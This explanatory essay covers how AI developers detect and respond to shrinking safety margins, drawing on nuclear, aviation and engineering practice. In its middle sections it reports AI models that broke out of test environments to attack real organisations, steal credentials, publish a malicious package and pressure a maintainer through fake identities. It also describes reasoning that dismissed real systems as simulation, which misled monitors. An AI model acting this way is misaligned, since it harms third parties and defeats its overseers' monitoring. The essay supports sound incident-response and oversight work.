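# How AI developers should respond when a deployed system's safety margin falls short

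## What is a safety margin in an AI system?

A safety margin is the gap between the risk or stress that people believe a system can withstand and the level they expect it to meet. Engineers build such gaps into bridges, lifts and aircraft because loads vary, materials age and people misuse things. AI developers also depend on margins when they release a model. They may assume that the model is well short of having dangerous abilities, that its protections will withstand sustained attempts to break them, or that harmful behaviour is rare enough to tolerate.

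Sometimes the company then learns that the gap is smaller than it assumed. This is a margin shortfall, and the company has to decide how sure to be before acting, whether to stop the system, what to fix, and whom to tell. These decisions are hard unless the company knew what the margin was to begin with, and AI developers have found margins much harder to state than structural engineers have.

### The engineer's definition

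Engineers express the margin as a factor of safety, which is strength divided by expected load. If a beam breaks at 2,000 kilograms and the designer expects it to carry at most 1,000, its factor of safety is 2. The load could double, or rust could halve the beam's strength, before the beam broke. At a factor of 1 there is no margin, and below 1 the expected load is enough to break the beam.

A beam's actual safety factor can differ from the one a building code or contract requires. If the steel came from a bad batch, the factor might be 1.4 when everyone believes it is 2. The floor still stands and people still walk on it, but the expected load now uses about 70 per cent of the beam's strength instead of half.

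Load and strength both vary. Floors are fuller on some days than on others, and two beams from the same mill differ slightly in strength. So engineers also treat both as probability distributions and calculate the chance that load exceeds strength. The factor of 2 is a simple way to keep that chance small.

### Three forms of the margin in AI

The most direct equivalent in AI is the distance between what a model can do and the level of ability at which it becomes dangerous. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the catastrophic-risk policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets one such level at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model is far below that level, even a determined user gains little from its full cooperation, so light protection is enough.

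Once a model can do a dangerous task, the margin must come from safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, or isolating it from other systems. The margin is then the effort needed to defeat the safeguards divided by the effort the developer expects attackers to spend. If a skilled attacker needs 200 hours to get past a filter and the developer expects nobody to spend more than 50, the margin is a factor of 4.

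The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In one area, the protection of models against theft and unauthorised access, it gives figures for the expected attacker. Signatories must plan for outsiders roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation and already have serious attack infrastructure, but start with no access to the company. This attacker is what an engineer would call the load, but the Code gives no figure for how far a company's defences should exceed it.

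Effort is also an unreliable measure, because an attacker may need to make it only once. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing any request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. Whoever finds one can publish it, and the next user can then copy and paste it in seconds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a 2025 amendment based on this point. The company judged that, for weapons misuse, large numbers of people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

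The margin can also be the amount of harmful behaviour a developer can tolerate divided by the amount it expects, which is the rate of harmful behaviour multiplied by the amount of use. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in ten million conversations, and the developer has decided that it can tolerate one such answer a day. At one million conversations a day, the model gives a harmful answer once every ten days, so the margin is a factor of 10. At fifty million a day, the same unchanged model gives five harmful answers a day, and the margin falls to a factor of 0.2.

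*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an invented example of how a commercial decision can reduce this margin. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests per hour that customers may send. Autonomous agents built on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, now run without interruption. Startups sell them widely, and people use them for political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. The higher limit increased both the volume of use and what users could get the unchanged model to do, which illustrates that the forms of the margin are not independent.

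A developer can also rely on one form of safety margin when another is no longer enough. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the dangerous level, or if they had passed that level but the required safeguards were in place and a further check had found no need for stronger ones. Once a model passes that level, safety depends on its filters and access controls instead of its limited capabilities, so a shortfall in the filters matters much more than it did before.

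### A worked example: the 6x buffer

In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) tried to quantify how far a system was from being dangerous. The company has since abandoned the scheme, but its arithmetic is still the clearest way to see how such a margin shrinks.

The unit was effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that training the model would have taken without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. If a company uses the same amount of calculation as last year, but better methods produce a model that would have needed four times as much under the old ones, effective compute has grown 4x. Anthropic proposed to track it through measured performance, such as how well a model predicts text held back for testing.

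The company committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute. It also committed to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to trigger early and aimed for a 6x buffer between the trigger and the level of real concern. The buffer was larger than the 4x testing interval so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

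Set the trigger at 1, which puts the level of concern at 6, and follow a model that just misses the trigger:

| Moment | Effective compute (trigger = 1) | Factor remaining before the level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| A test finds the model just below the trigger | 1 | 6 |
| The next test, after a 4x increase | 4 | 1.5 |
| Better prompting and tools add the equivalent of 2x | 8 | 0.75 |

The gains multiply to 8, a third more than the 6 needed to reach the line. It is easy to add 4 and 2 instead and conclude that the model had only just reached it.

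If everything had worked, the test at 4x would have shown the danger, and Anthropic would have paused unless the stronger safeguards were ready. The buffer was therefore large enough for a developer that tested on time and whose tests were accurate. It was not enough if the test at 4x underestimated the model's capabilities, or if someone stole the paused model and improved it. A more basic problem was that the buffer was measured in compute, and nobody could say how much closer a given amount of compute would bring a user to building a weapon.

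Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in October 2024, after thirteen months. It explained in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer to require. It kept the 4x step as a trigger for fuller testing, but extended the testing interval from three months to six because quarterly deadlines had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for improving it. If the company could not make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

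A complete rewrite followed in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers the threats it considers, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic also describes the "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make, but it recommends this to the whole industry and does not commit to it unconditionally. Such an argument is close to what other industries call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

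With a 6x buffer, anyone who trusted the measurements could work out how much margin was left, but the argument that replaced it has no such figure. It rests on premises, such as that the tests drew out the model's full ability, and a shortfall now means that one of them has turned out to be false. The developer then has to judge how much of the argument still holds and rebuild the rest before relying on it again.

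### The definition in the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code uses the term "safety margin" directly. Signatories first set criteria for accepting systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. For the main dangers these criteria take the form of measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. Signatories then apply the criteria "incorporating a safety margin", which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

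- the sources of risk, for example a model that gains capabilities after the assessment;
- the assessments themselves, for example tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments;
- the effectiveness of safeguards, for example when someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

This is a good list of what the margin has to absorb, but it does not settle how wide the margin should be. The Code gives no number, and its glossary has no entry for "safety margin". It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating the risk, so the company still has to decide the width. The amount of use is covered separately, in an appendix that lists the number of users among the sources of risk.

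What gives the definition some bite is the paperwork. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report that justifies the risk and gives details of the margin. The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that takes this seriously has written down, before release, what a shortfall would look like. (If the risk stops being acceptable, the Code's remedies run from restrictions to recall.)

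Its reach is limited, however. The experts who chaired the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote this chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the obligations it covers.

### Why a model is harder to measure than a beam

An engineer can measure a beam's strength by loading an identical one until it breaks. Capability tests on an AI model are less conclusive. If the model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Testing therefore establishes the minimum a model can do, but safety depends on knowing the maximum. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was not then possible "to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

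Safety training can make test results less reliable. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous tasks may decline them during a test, and a careless tester will record that it cannot do them. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues raised this in 2023 as something a deceptive system might do. By 2026 Anthropic cited it as a reason for not guaranteeing that it would meet its own standard on misaligned systems, writing that the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

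Models can also become more capable after the assessment. Developers ship incremental updates, and outside researchers find new ways to get more from a deployed model, such as giving it tools, adding software that lets it act as an agent or automating the search for good prompts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such gains can arrive faster than a new base model, which takes months to develop, so an assessment made at release may not have allowed for them.

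Unlike wind acting on a building, people who want to misuse a model look for its weakest safeguard, and they change their methods when a developer closes a gap. This undermines the engineer's probability calculation, which is simplest when load and strength vary independently. Attackers shift the load to wherever strength is lowest, so a safeguard that held against last year's attacks may have very little margin against this year's.

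Engineers usually use a larger safety factor when they know little about a material. The same reasoning applies to AI, where margins should be wide at least until the tests improve. The drawback is that useful systems stay restricted or unreleased because of dangers that may not exist.

### Shortfall, near miss and incident

A shortfall is a discovery that the safety margin is too small, and it can be made even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, an inspector who finds that a building's steel is weak has found a shortfall. If a beam cracks over an empty room, that is a near miss, and if the floor collapses on people, that is an incident.

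Anthropic's 2023 policy covered a case in which only the safety margin falls short. In this case, the company learns that its tests failed to draw out a deployed model's full capabilities, and that the model can pass the dangerous-capability evaluations it had seemed to fail. The model itself has not changed, and perhaps nobody has misused it. Because a margin is meant to give the developer time to respond, Anthropic expected that in most such cases it would not have to withdraw the model.

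An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. Which incidents must be reported depends on the law. Under the European Commission's Code, serious incidents include a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

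Incidents and shortfalls often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the developer that decided to tolerate one harmful answer a day gets one a day, each is an incident and someone may need help, but the assumption about the margin has held. If monitoring shows that the true rate is five times the estimate, the margin is smaller than the developer believed, even if none of those answers happened to do any damage. The second situation is harder to act on because there is no victim or public pressure, and everyone in the company can see the downside of restricting a popular product.

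### Three senses of "deployed"

An AI system can be deployed to the public, inside the company that made it, or in a test where it can affect outside systems. The same model may have a comfortable safety margin in one of these settings and none in another.

Public deployment exposes a system to the most users and attackers. Internal deployment involves fewer people, but they often work with looser restrictions, and the system may have access to code, data and the training of its successors. Anthropic's 2024 policy required deployment safeguards to cover employees as well as customers, but for internal use it allowed access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive adversarial testing required for general release. By 2026, the company considered the near-term risk of sabotage by a misaligned model most applicable to systems used extensively within major AI companies.

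People easily forget that a test can be a deployment. A model under evaluation counts as deployed if it can reach the internet, whatever the developer intended, but not if it only answers quiz questions on a sealed machine. Its safeguards may also be weaker than the public version's, since evaluators often need to see what it can do without them. The EU Code, for example, has signatories give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Refusal training and filters then contribute little or nothing to the safety margin, which depends mostly on how well the test environment is isolated.

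## How does a developer learn that the margin is too thin?

A system with too thin a safety margin usually looks the same as one with an ample margin, so a developer has to look for the shortfall or wait for someone else to find it. The developer can monitor the system live, review stored records later, let outsiders test it, listen to users, or hear from those the system has harmed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers, and for months the company did not learn of it in any of these ways.

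### How Anthropic found the break-ins

The models were being tested in environments from which they could reach outside systems, although nobody at Anthropic knew that. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environments. Each model was given a capture-the-flag exercise, a fictional scenario in which it had to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. As is usual in such tests, the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products were off, so network isolation was the main protection. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

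On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. The company began the review on July 23, saw signs of internet access, and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, but still had not reached one of the three organisations when it went public on July 30.

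In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

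These incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone at Anthropic who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, older than the other three, the earliest of which dated from April. It was carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in a batch of transcripts that its scan had missed, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was preparing to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the miss to the use of agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The company had chosen this method to save time. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2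 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic a week before it disclosed the fourth case. He pointed out that the earliest known break-in had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that he saw nothing in the company's answers to suggest its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The record up to July supports him. Anthropic already had the transcripts but examined them for this problem only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it conceded that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to find the problem sooner. It is impossible to test whether Anthropic would eventually have found the break-ins on its own. Casar had asked for relevant information, including whether anyone at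 Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23 and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. By his account, Anthropic's reply did not address this.

Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release audits, too, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Such audits can find only failures that their scenarios give a model the chance to commit.

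### What each route can see

Only live monitoring lets a developer stop harm while it is happening, but it catches only what its builders thought to look for. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes an exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. Within about an hour, staff had terminated every run and isolated the machines. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving it.

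AISI found its problem in days, while Anthropic took months. But the activity had begun on July 25, and the alert came from general network monitoring. AISI had no monitoring of the agents' actions. If the agent had used an ordinary connection instead of Tor, the alert might have come later or not at all.

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three break-ins. New live monitors, built to detect escapes from test environments, caught the behaviour reliably, though success on known cases is weak evidence that they would catch unknown ones. The cyber filters from Anthropic's public products flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. These filters would have stopped the break-ins, but Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they would stop the tests too.

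Reviewing stored records comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it lets a developer check old data for newly suspected problems, provided the company kept the data. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that privacy-protecting defaults leave investigators with less complete records, and advises companies to resolve this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. People also cannot read millions of transcripts, so an AI model reads most of them, and the text can mislead it.

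Anthropic tested its monitor for stored transcripts on the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. The opposite happened with the internal research model's break-in, which the monitor flagged only because the model had written that it was causing harm. The monitor found nothing in the actions alone. A developer therefore needs to run the monitor both with and without the model's reasoning.

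Outside testers are valuable because they make different assumptions from the developer. AISI's agents tried to deceive real people, which AISI said it had not seen before. But a test with the safeguards off measures the model and reveals little about how well the public product's filters work. Outsiders also make mistakes, as the environments Irregular supplied show. METR (2026) reported that summer that an initial scan of its past evaluations had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

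How much a tester can discover depends heavily on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who have only a developer's report can find a flaw in its argument but not a break-in that the developer has left out or does not know about. METR's later agreement to investigate the four incidents gives it much broader access, including to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

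Huge numbers of people use a public product under real conditions, but they see only what it does and have to guess why. From late August 2025, programmers complained that the code Claude wrote had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code* lists their explanations, including deliberate throttling, cheaper versions of the model and the users' own increasingly tangled projects. Anthropic eventually confirmed two bugs, in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and credited user feedback with helping to identify them, although many users had guessed the wrong cause.

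La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de "sabotear" su trabajo* reports that developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work in November 2026. Anthropic denied it and blamed excessive caution, in which the model clings to rules it has set itself during long tasks. One accuser cited Claude's own admissions of error, but in Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?*, the entrepreneur Drew Breunig cautions that a model under pressure will readily confess to a mistake even when its decision was sound. Complaints like these are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot establish what is wrong.

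A developer that waits for victims to complain will miss harms that they don't notice or can't trace to it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. The models had mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a victim who did notice would probably have assumed it was ordinary crime. PyPI's automatic security removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic found out from its own transcripts.

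### How much evidence is enough?

How a developer learns that the margin is too thin depends on what it had assumed. If it assumed that something cannot happen, one confirmed case proves it wrong. One such assumption is that a test network is sealed. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests when it saw signs of internet access, a day before it identified the break-ins.

An assumption about how *often* something happens needs more evidence. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests before release and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Dividing 3 by the number of tests works for any large sample with no failures.)

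At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. The tests do not show that these failures occur, but they cannot rule them out. The developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, so testing before release cannot replace checks on a system in use.

Now suppose that the developer examines 1,000 randomly chosen real uses and finds 5 failures. The estimated rate is 0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.16 to 1.2 per cent. The whole interval lies above 0.1 per cent, so five events have refuted the old assumption. Fewer might not have done so:

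| Failures found in 1,000 random uses | Chance of finding at least this many if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

A developer that finds two or three failures should not dismiss them as bad luck. It can check a few thousand more uses, which is a small effort given the consequences of being wrong about a product that people use 10 million times a day.

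The tests may have been so reassuring because they did not resemble real use, which is the usual cause. If so, the 0.1 per cent bound applied only to the tests, not to the product. Anthropic describes building tests that represent a system's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

### Why reports are not a random sample

The five failures were convincing because the developer chose the 1,000 uses at random, whereas reports from outside are rarely a random sample. Users report what they notice, and they are quicker to notice a program that crashes than one that is subtly wrong. People who get past a safeguard on purpose have good reason not to report it. A news story can multiply complaints within a week even though the model has not changed. Several reports can also share a cause. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company after the same confusion over its name, so they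 are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

For these reasons, a developer cannot estimate the failure rate by dividing reports by uses. Suppose it receives five confirmed reports on a day with 10 million uses. Division gives one failure in 2 million uses. But if users report only one failure in 200, there were about 1,000 failures that day, or one in 10,000 uses. The reports do show that there were at least five failures. If the developer had assumed an average of one a day, that is good reason to doubt the assumption, no matter how the five were found. However, no number of reports can establish a maximum, and an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

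Adversarial tests have the opposite bias. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warned that these rates probably overstate the danger, because the automated auditor running the test tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. The results are therefore useful for comparing Mythos 5 with its successors, but not for estimating how often it misbehaves in deployment.

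Even a search of every stored record can miss cases if its filter discards them. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known break-ins again, but this is limited evidence that the filter catches most cases. A filter that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it set up the scan. A better check would be to closely read a random sample of the transcripts that the first pass discarded.

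### The first hours

When a worrying report arrives, the developer seldom knows whether it is a fluke or a sign that the safety margin is too thin. The evidence that could settle the question is already at risk, because logs expire, engineers repair the faulty set-up, and a new version of the model replaces the old one.

Somebody has to be in charge from the start. Microsoft lists clear ownership among the practices that carry over unchanged from ordinary security incidents, along with containment before investigation, which means taking the first steps to stop a problem from spreading before anyone knows its cause. Its guidance calls for at least one such step that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. Without an owner, a warning can go unaddressed. Casar notes that an OpenAI team observed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but that nobody escalated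 its significance.

Containment can destroy evidence if the team is careless. Isolating a machine keeps its contents, whereas wiping it does not. Before anyone repairs anything, the owner should have the team save:

- the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results that came back;
- the exact version of the model, with its prompt, settings and tools, and a note of which safeguards were on;
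- the configuration of the environment and the network logs, which record what left the machine whatever the model wrote about it.

Anthropic could still question the early version of Opus 4.6 about the January break-in because it had kept both the model and the transcript. Good records also let a company correct itself. On September 10 Anthropic amended its account of the internal research model, which had tried to access several neighbouring systems but got into only one.

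The next step is to try to reproduce the behaviour more than once, because the same model can act differently each time in the same situation. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real target. When researchers later replayed the episode from around that point, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, and they concluded that the original outcome may have been luck. Replays can also confirm a concern, as in Anthropic's October analysis of the AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. These figures measure how often a model attacks from a chosen point, so the developer still has to find out how often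 a model reaches that point.

Throughout, the team should record what happened separately from what it thinks the events mean. Anthropic's July account mixed the two. Anthropic had observed Mythos 5 upload a malicious package while writing in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. The company interpreted this to mean that the model believed what it wrote, and concluded from that interpretation that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

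Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew its claim about the model's belief, saying that it should not have relied solely on the model's own statements. Researchers had shown the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the systems as real for about 1 per cent of its actions. The company now attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

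What the developer must fix depends on which of these interpretations is correct. If the open network connection was the whole problem, closing it restores the margin. If the model also tends to explain away signs that it is doing real harm, it has that weakness in every other setting where it runs, including those where the network is supposed to be open.

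## What do nuclear power, aviation and building engineering require?

A developer that finds a shortfall usually has to decide, before it knows the cause, whether to keep the system running. Operators of reactors, aircraft and tall buildings have faced the same decision for decades. US nuclear plants have the most explicit procedure of the three, with deadlines set in advance. In aviation, the regulator let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a first crash while Boeing prepared a fix, and a second aircraft crashed. In 1978, welders secretly strengthened New York's Citicorp Center while its tenants kept working inside.

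### Limiting conditions for operation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Each licence includes technical specifications derived from the plant's safety analysis. The federal regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) sets out what they must contain.

Some of the specifications set safety limits on important variables, such as temperature and pressure, to protect the barriers around the radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees.

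Limiting conditions for operation apply much earlier. They are the "lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". If a backup pump covered by these conditions breaks, the operator must either shut down the reactor or follow the remedial steps in the specifications until the pump works again, even if the reactor is running well and nobody has shown that an accident is likely.

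The list covers equipment that the safety analysis relies on to prevent or limit an accident. It also covers anything that operating experience or a risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety, so a plant's designers do not have to foresee everything. The specifications generally require all of a system's redundant parts to work, because the plant must be able to lose one and still be safe. A plant with one of these parts broken can still operate safely, but it has lost some of its margin.

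### One failed generator

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the pumps that remove it need electricity. The plant normally gets its electricity from the grid and keeps diesel generators as a backup. The NRC's *AFW System*, a set of model specifications for reactors designed by Westinghouse, requires two working grid connections and two working generators whenever the reactor is running or still hot.

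Suppose one generator starts normally in its monthly test, but a bearing runs hot. The generator has not failed, so someone has to judge whether it would still do its job in an emergency. This judgement is called an operability determination. The NRC's guide for inspectors, *Operability Determinations* (2019), explains the process and uses the hot bearing as an example. A senior reactor operator on the shift, who holds an NRC licence, makes the decision. Engineers may write the analysis, but the operator has to approve it.

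The operator can presume that equipment works until there is evidence of a problem that would substantially affect its function. After that, the operator needs "reasonable assurance" that it works, which means a high degree of confidence but not certainty. The operator must classify the equipment as either operable or inoperable, even while investigating it. If the information is incomplete, the operator collects whatever could change the classification and then decides promptly.

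Under the guide, the operator also cannot keep the generator in service on the grounds that power cuts are rare, because the determination assumes that the emergency happens. If the generator fails a test, staff cannot repeat the test until it passes without finding out why it failed. The determination may also have to include a search for the same fault in similar equipment, called an extent-of-condition review.

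Perhaps the operator accepts the hot bearing and orders extra temperature checks as a temporary measure. The next day the generator fails to start. It is now plainly inoperable, so no determination is necessary and the deadlines begin:

| Time since the failure | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, then every 8 hours | Checked that the grid connections are available |
| 24 hours | Ruled out the same fault in the second generator, or started it successfully |
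| 72 hours | Repaired the failed generator |
| 78 hours, if it is still broken | Shut the reactor down, though it remains hot |
| 84 hours, if it is still broken | Cooled the reactor to a lower-temperature shutdown state |

A short time limit on repairs keeps the risk small. Suppose that the plant loses grid power once every 25 years and that the second generator fails to start one time in 50. The chance of losing the grid and having no working generator during a 72-hour repair is then about 1 in 150,000. Over a year of running with one generator, it would be about 1 in 1,250. The 24-hour check matters because, if the second generator has the same fault and will not start, the risk over 72 hours rises to about 1 in 3,000. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards.

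The deadlines get shorter as the plant loses more protection. If both generators are out, the operator has two hours to restore one. If three or more of the four power sources fail, the operator must begin shutdown actions within an hour.

Shutting down is not always the safer choice, however. A plant needs its auxiliary feedwater pumps to shut down safely, because they help cool the reactor afterwards. If none of them works, the model specifications suspend all requirements to shut down until one does. An operator can also ask the NRC not to enforce a deadline if shutting down would bring no safety benefit, or if severe weather has weakened the electricity grid.

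Repair deadlines also vary from plant to plant. The NRC's *AC Sources*, one plant's own specification, allows seven days to repair a generator instead of three. The model specifications let plants with an approved programme calculate some deadlines from the current risk. In both cases the operator has a deadline, or a method for calculating one, before the failure and does not have to negotiate one while the generator is broken.

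### When the plant must tell the regulator

If mechanics repair the generator on the second day, the operator probably does not have to call the NRC. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* exempts the failure of a single component from one of its main reporting duties if redundant equipment could have done the job. If the repair overruns and the operator begins the required shutdown, it must report the shutdown within four hours.

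The plant has eight hours to report if the 24-hour check reveals that neither generator would have worked and the plant could have lost a safety function. The same deadline applies if the plant is in an unanalysed condition (a state its safety analysis never covered) that significantly degrades safety. This duty covers conditions that existed at any time in the three years before their discovery, even if nothing went wrong. During the event, the plant must also immediately report any plant behaviour that its staff do not understand.

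A manufacturer that sold a bad bearing to one nuclear plant may have sold the same bearing to others. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, part of the rules known as Part 21, gives a company 60 days from discovery to evaluate a fault that could create a substantial safety hazard. If the company needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report within those 60 days. Once the evaluation finds a defect, staff have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. The report must give the number and location of the defective parts. A supplier that cannot evaluate the fault must tell its customers within five working days, so that they can evaluate it.

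Sixty days is a long time for a defect that might affect many plants. But a plant that knows its own generator is unsafe has to act by its own deadlines, whatever the manufacturer is doing.

Too many reports can also be a problem. NRC staff once recommended dropping the requirement to report every condition outside a plant's design basis because, the NRC explained, some of the reports had little safety significance. The staff wanted to keep the requirement to report conditions that significantly degraded safety.

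### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down when the aircraft appears to be climbing too steeply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive on November 7 reminding pilots how to respond. It also decided that MCAS should be redesigned as a permanent fix, and it let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

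In December, FAA staff estimated what would happen if pilots had the directive but Boeing never fixed MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* gives the estimate as more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. International Business Times gave the period as 45 years, which would mean a crash every three years instead of every two.

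Most of those crashes lay far in the future, in a fleet that did not yet exist. On the committee's figures, the estimate works out at one crash per 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and at that rate, fewer than 400 aircraft flying for about seven months would have had roughly a 2 per cent chance of a crash. That risk is very high for an airliner, but it makes the decision to wait easier to understand.

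The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 flight crews would respond correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that they would have had to do this within 10 seconds amid confusing alarms. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken too long in a simulator, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in a hundred, the chance of a crash before July was more than 20 per cent.

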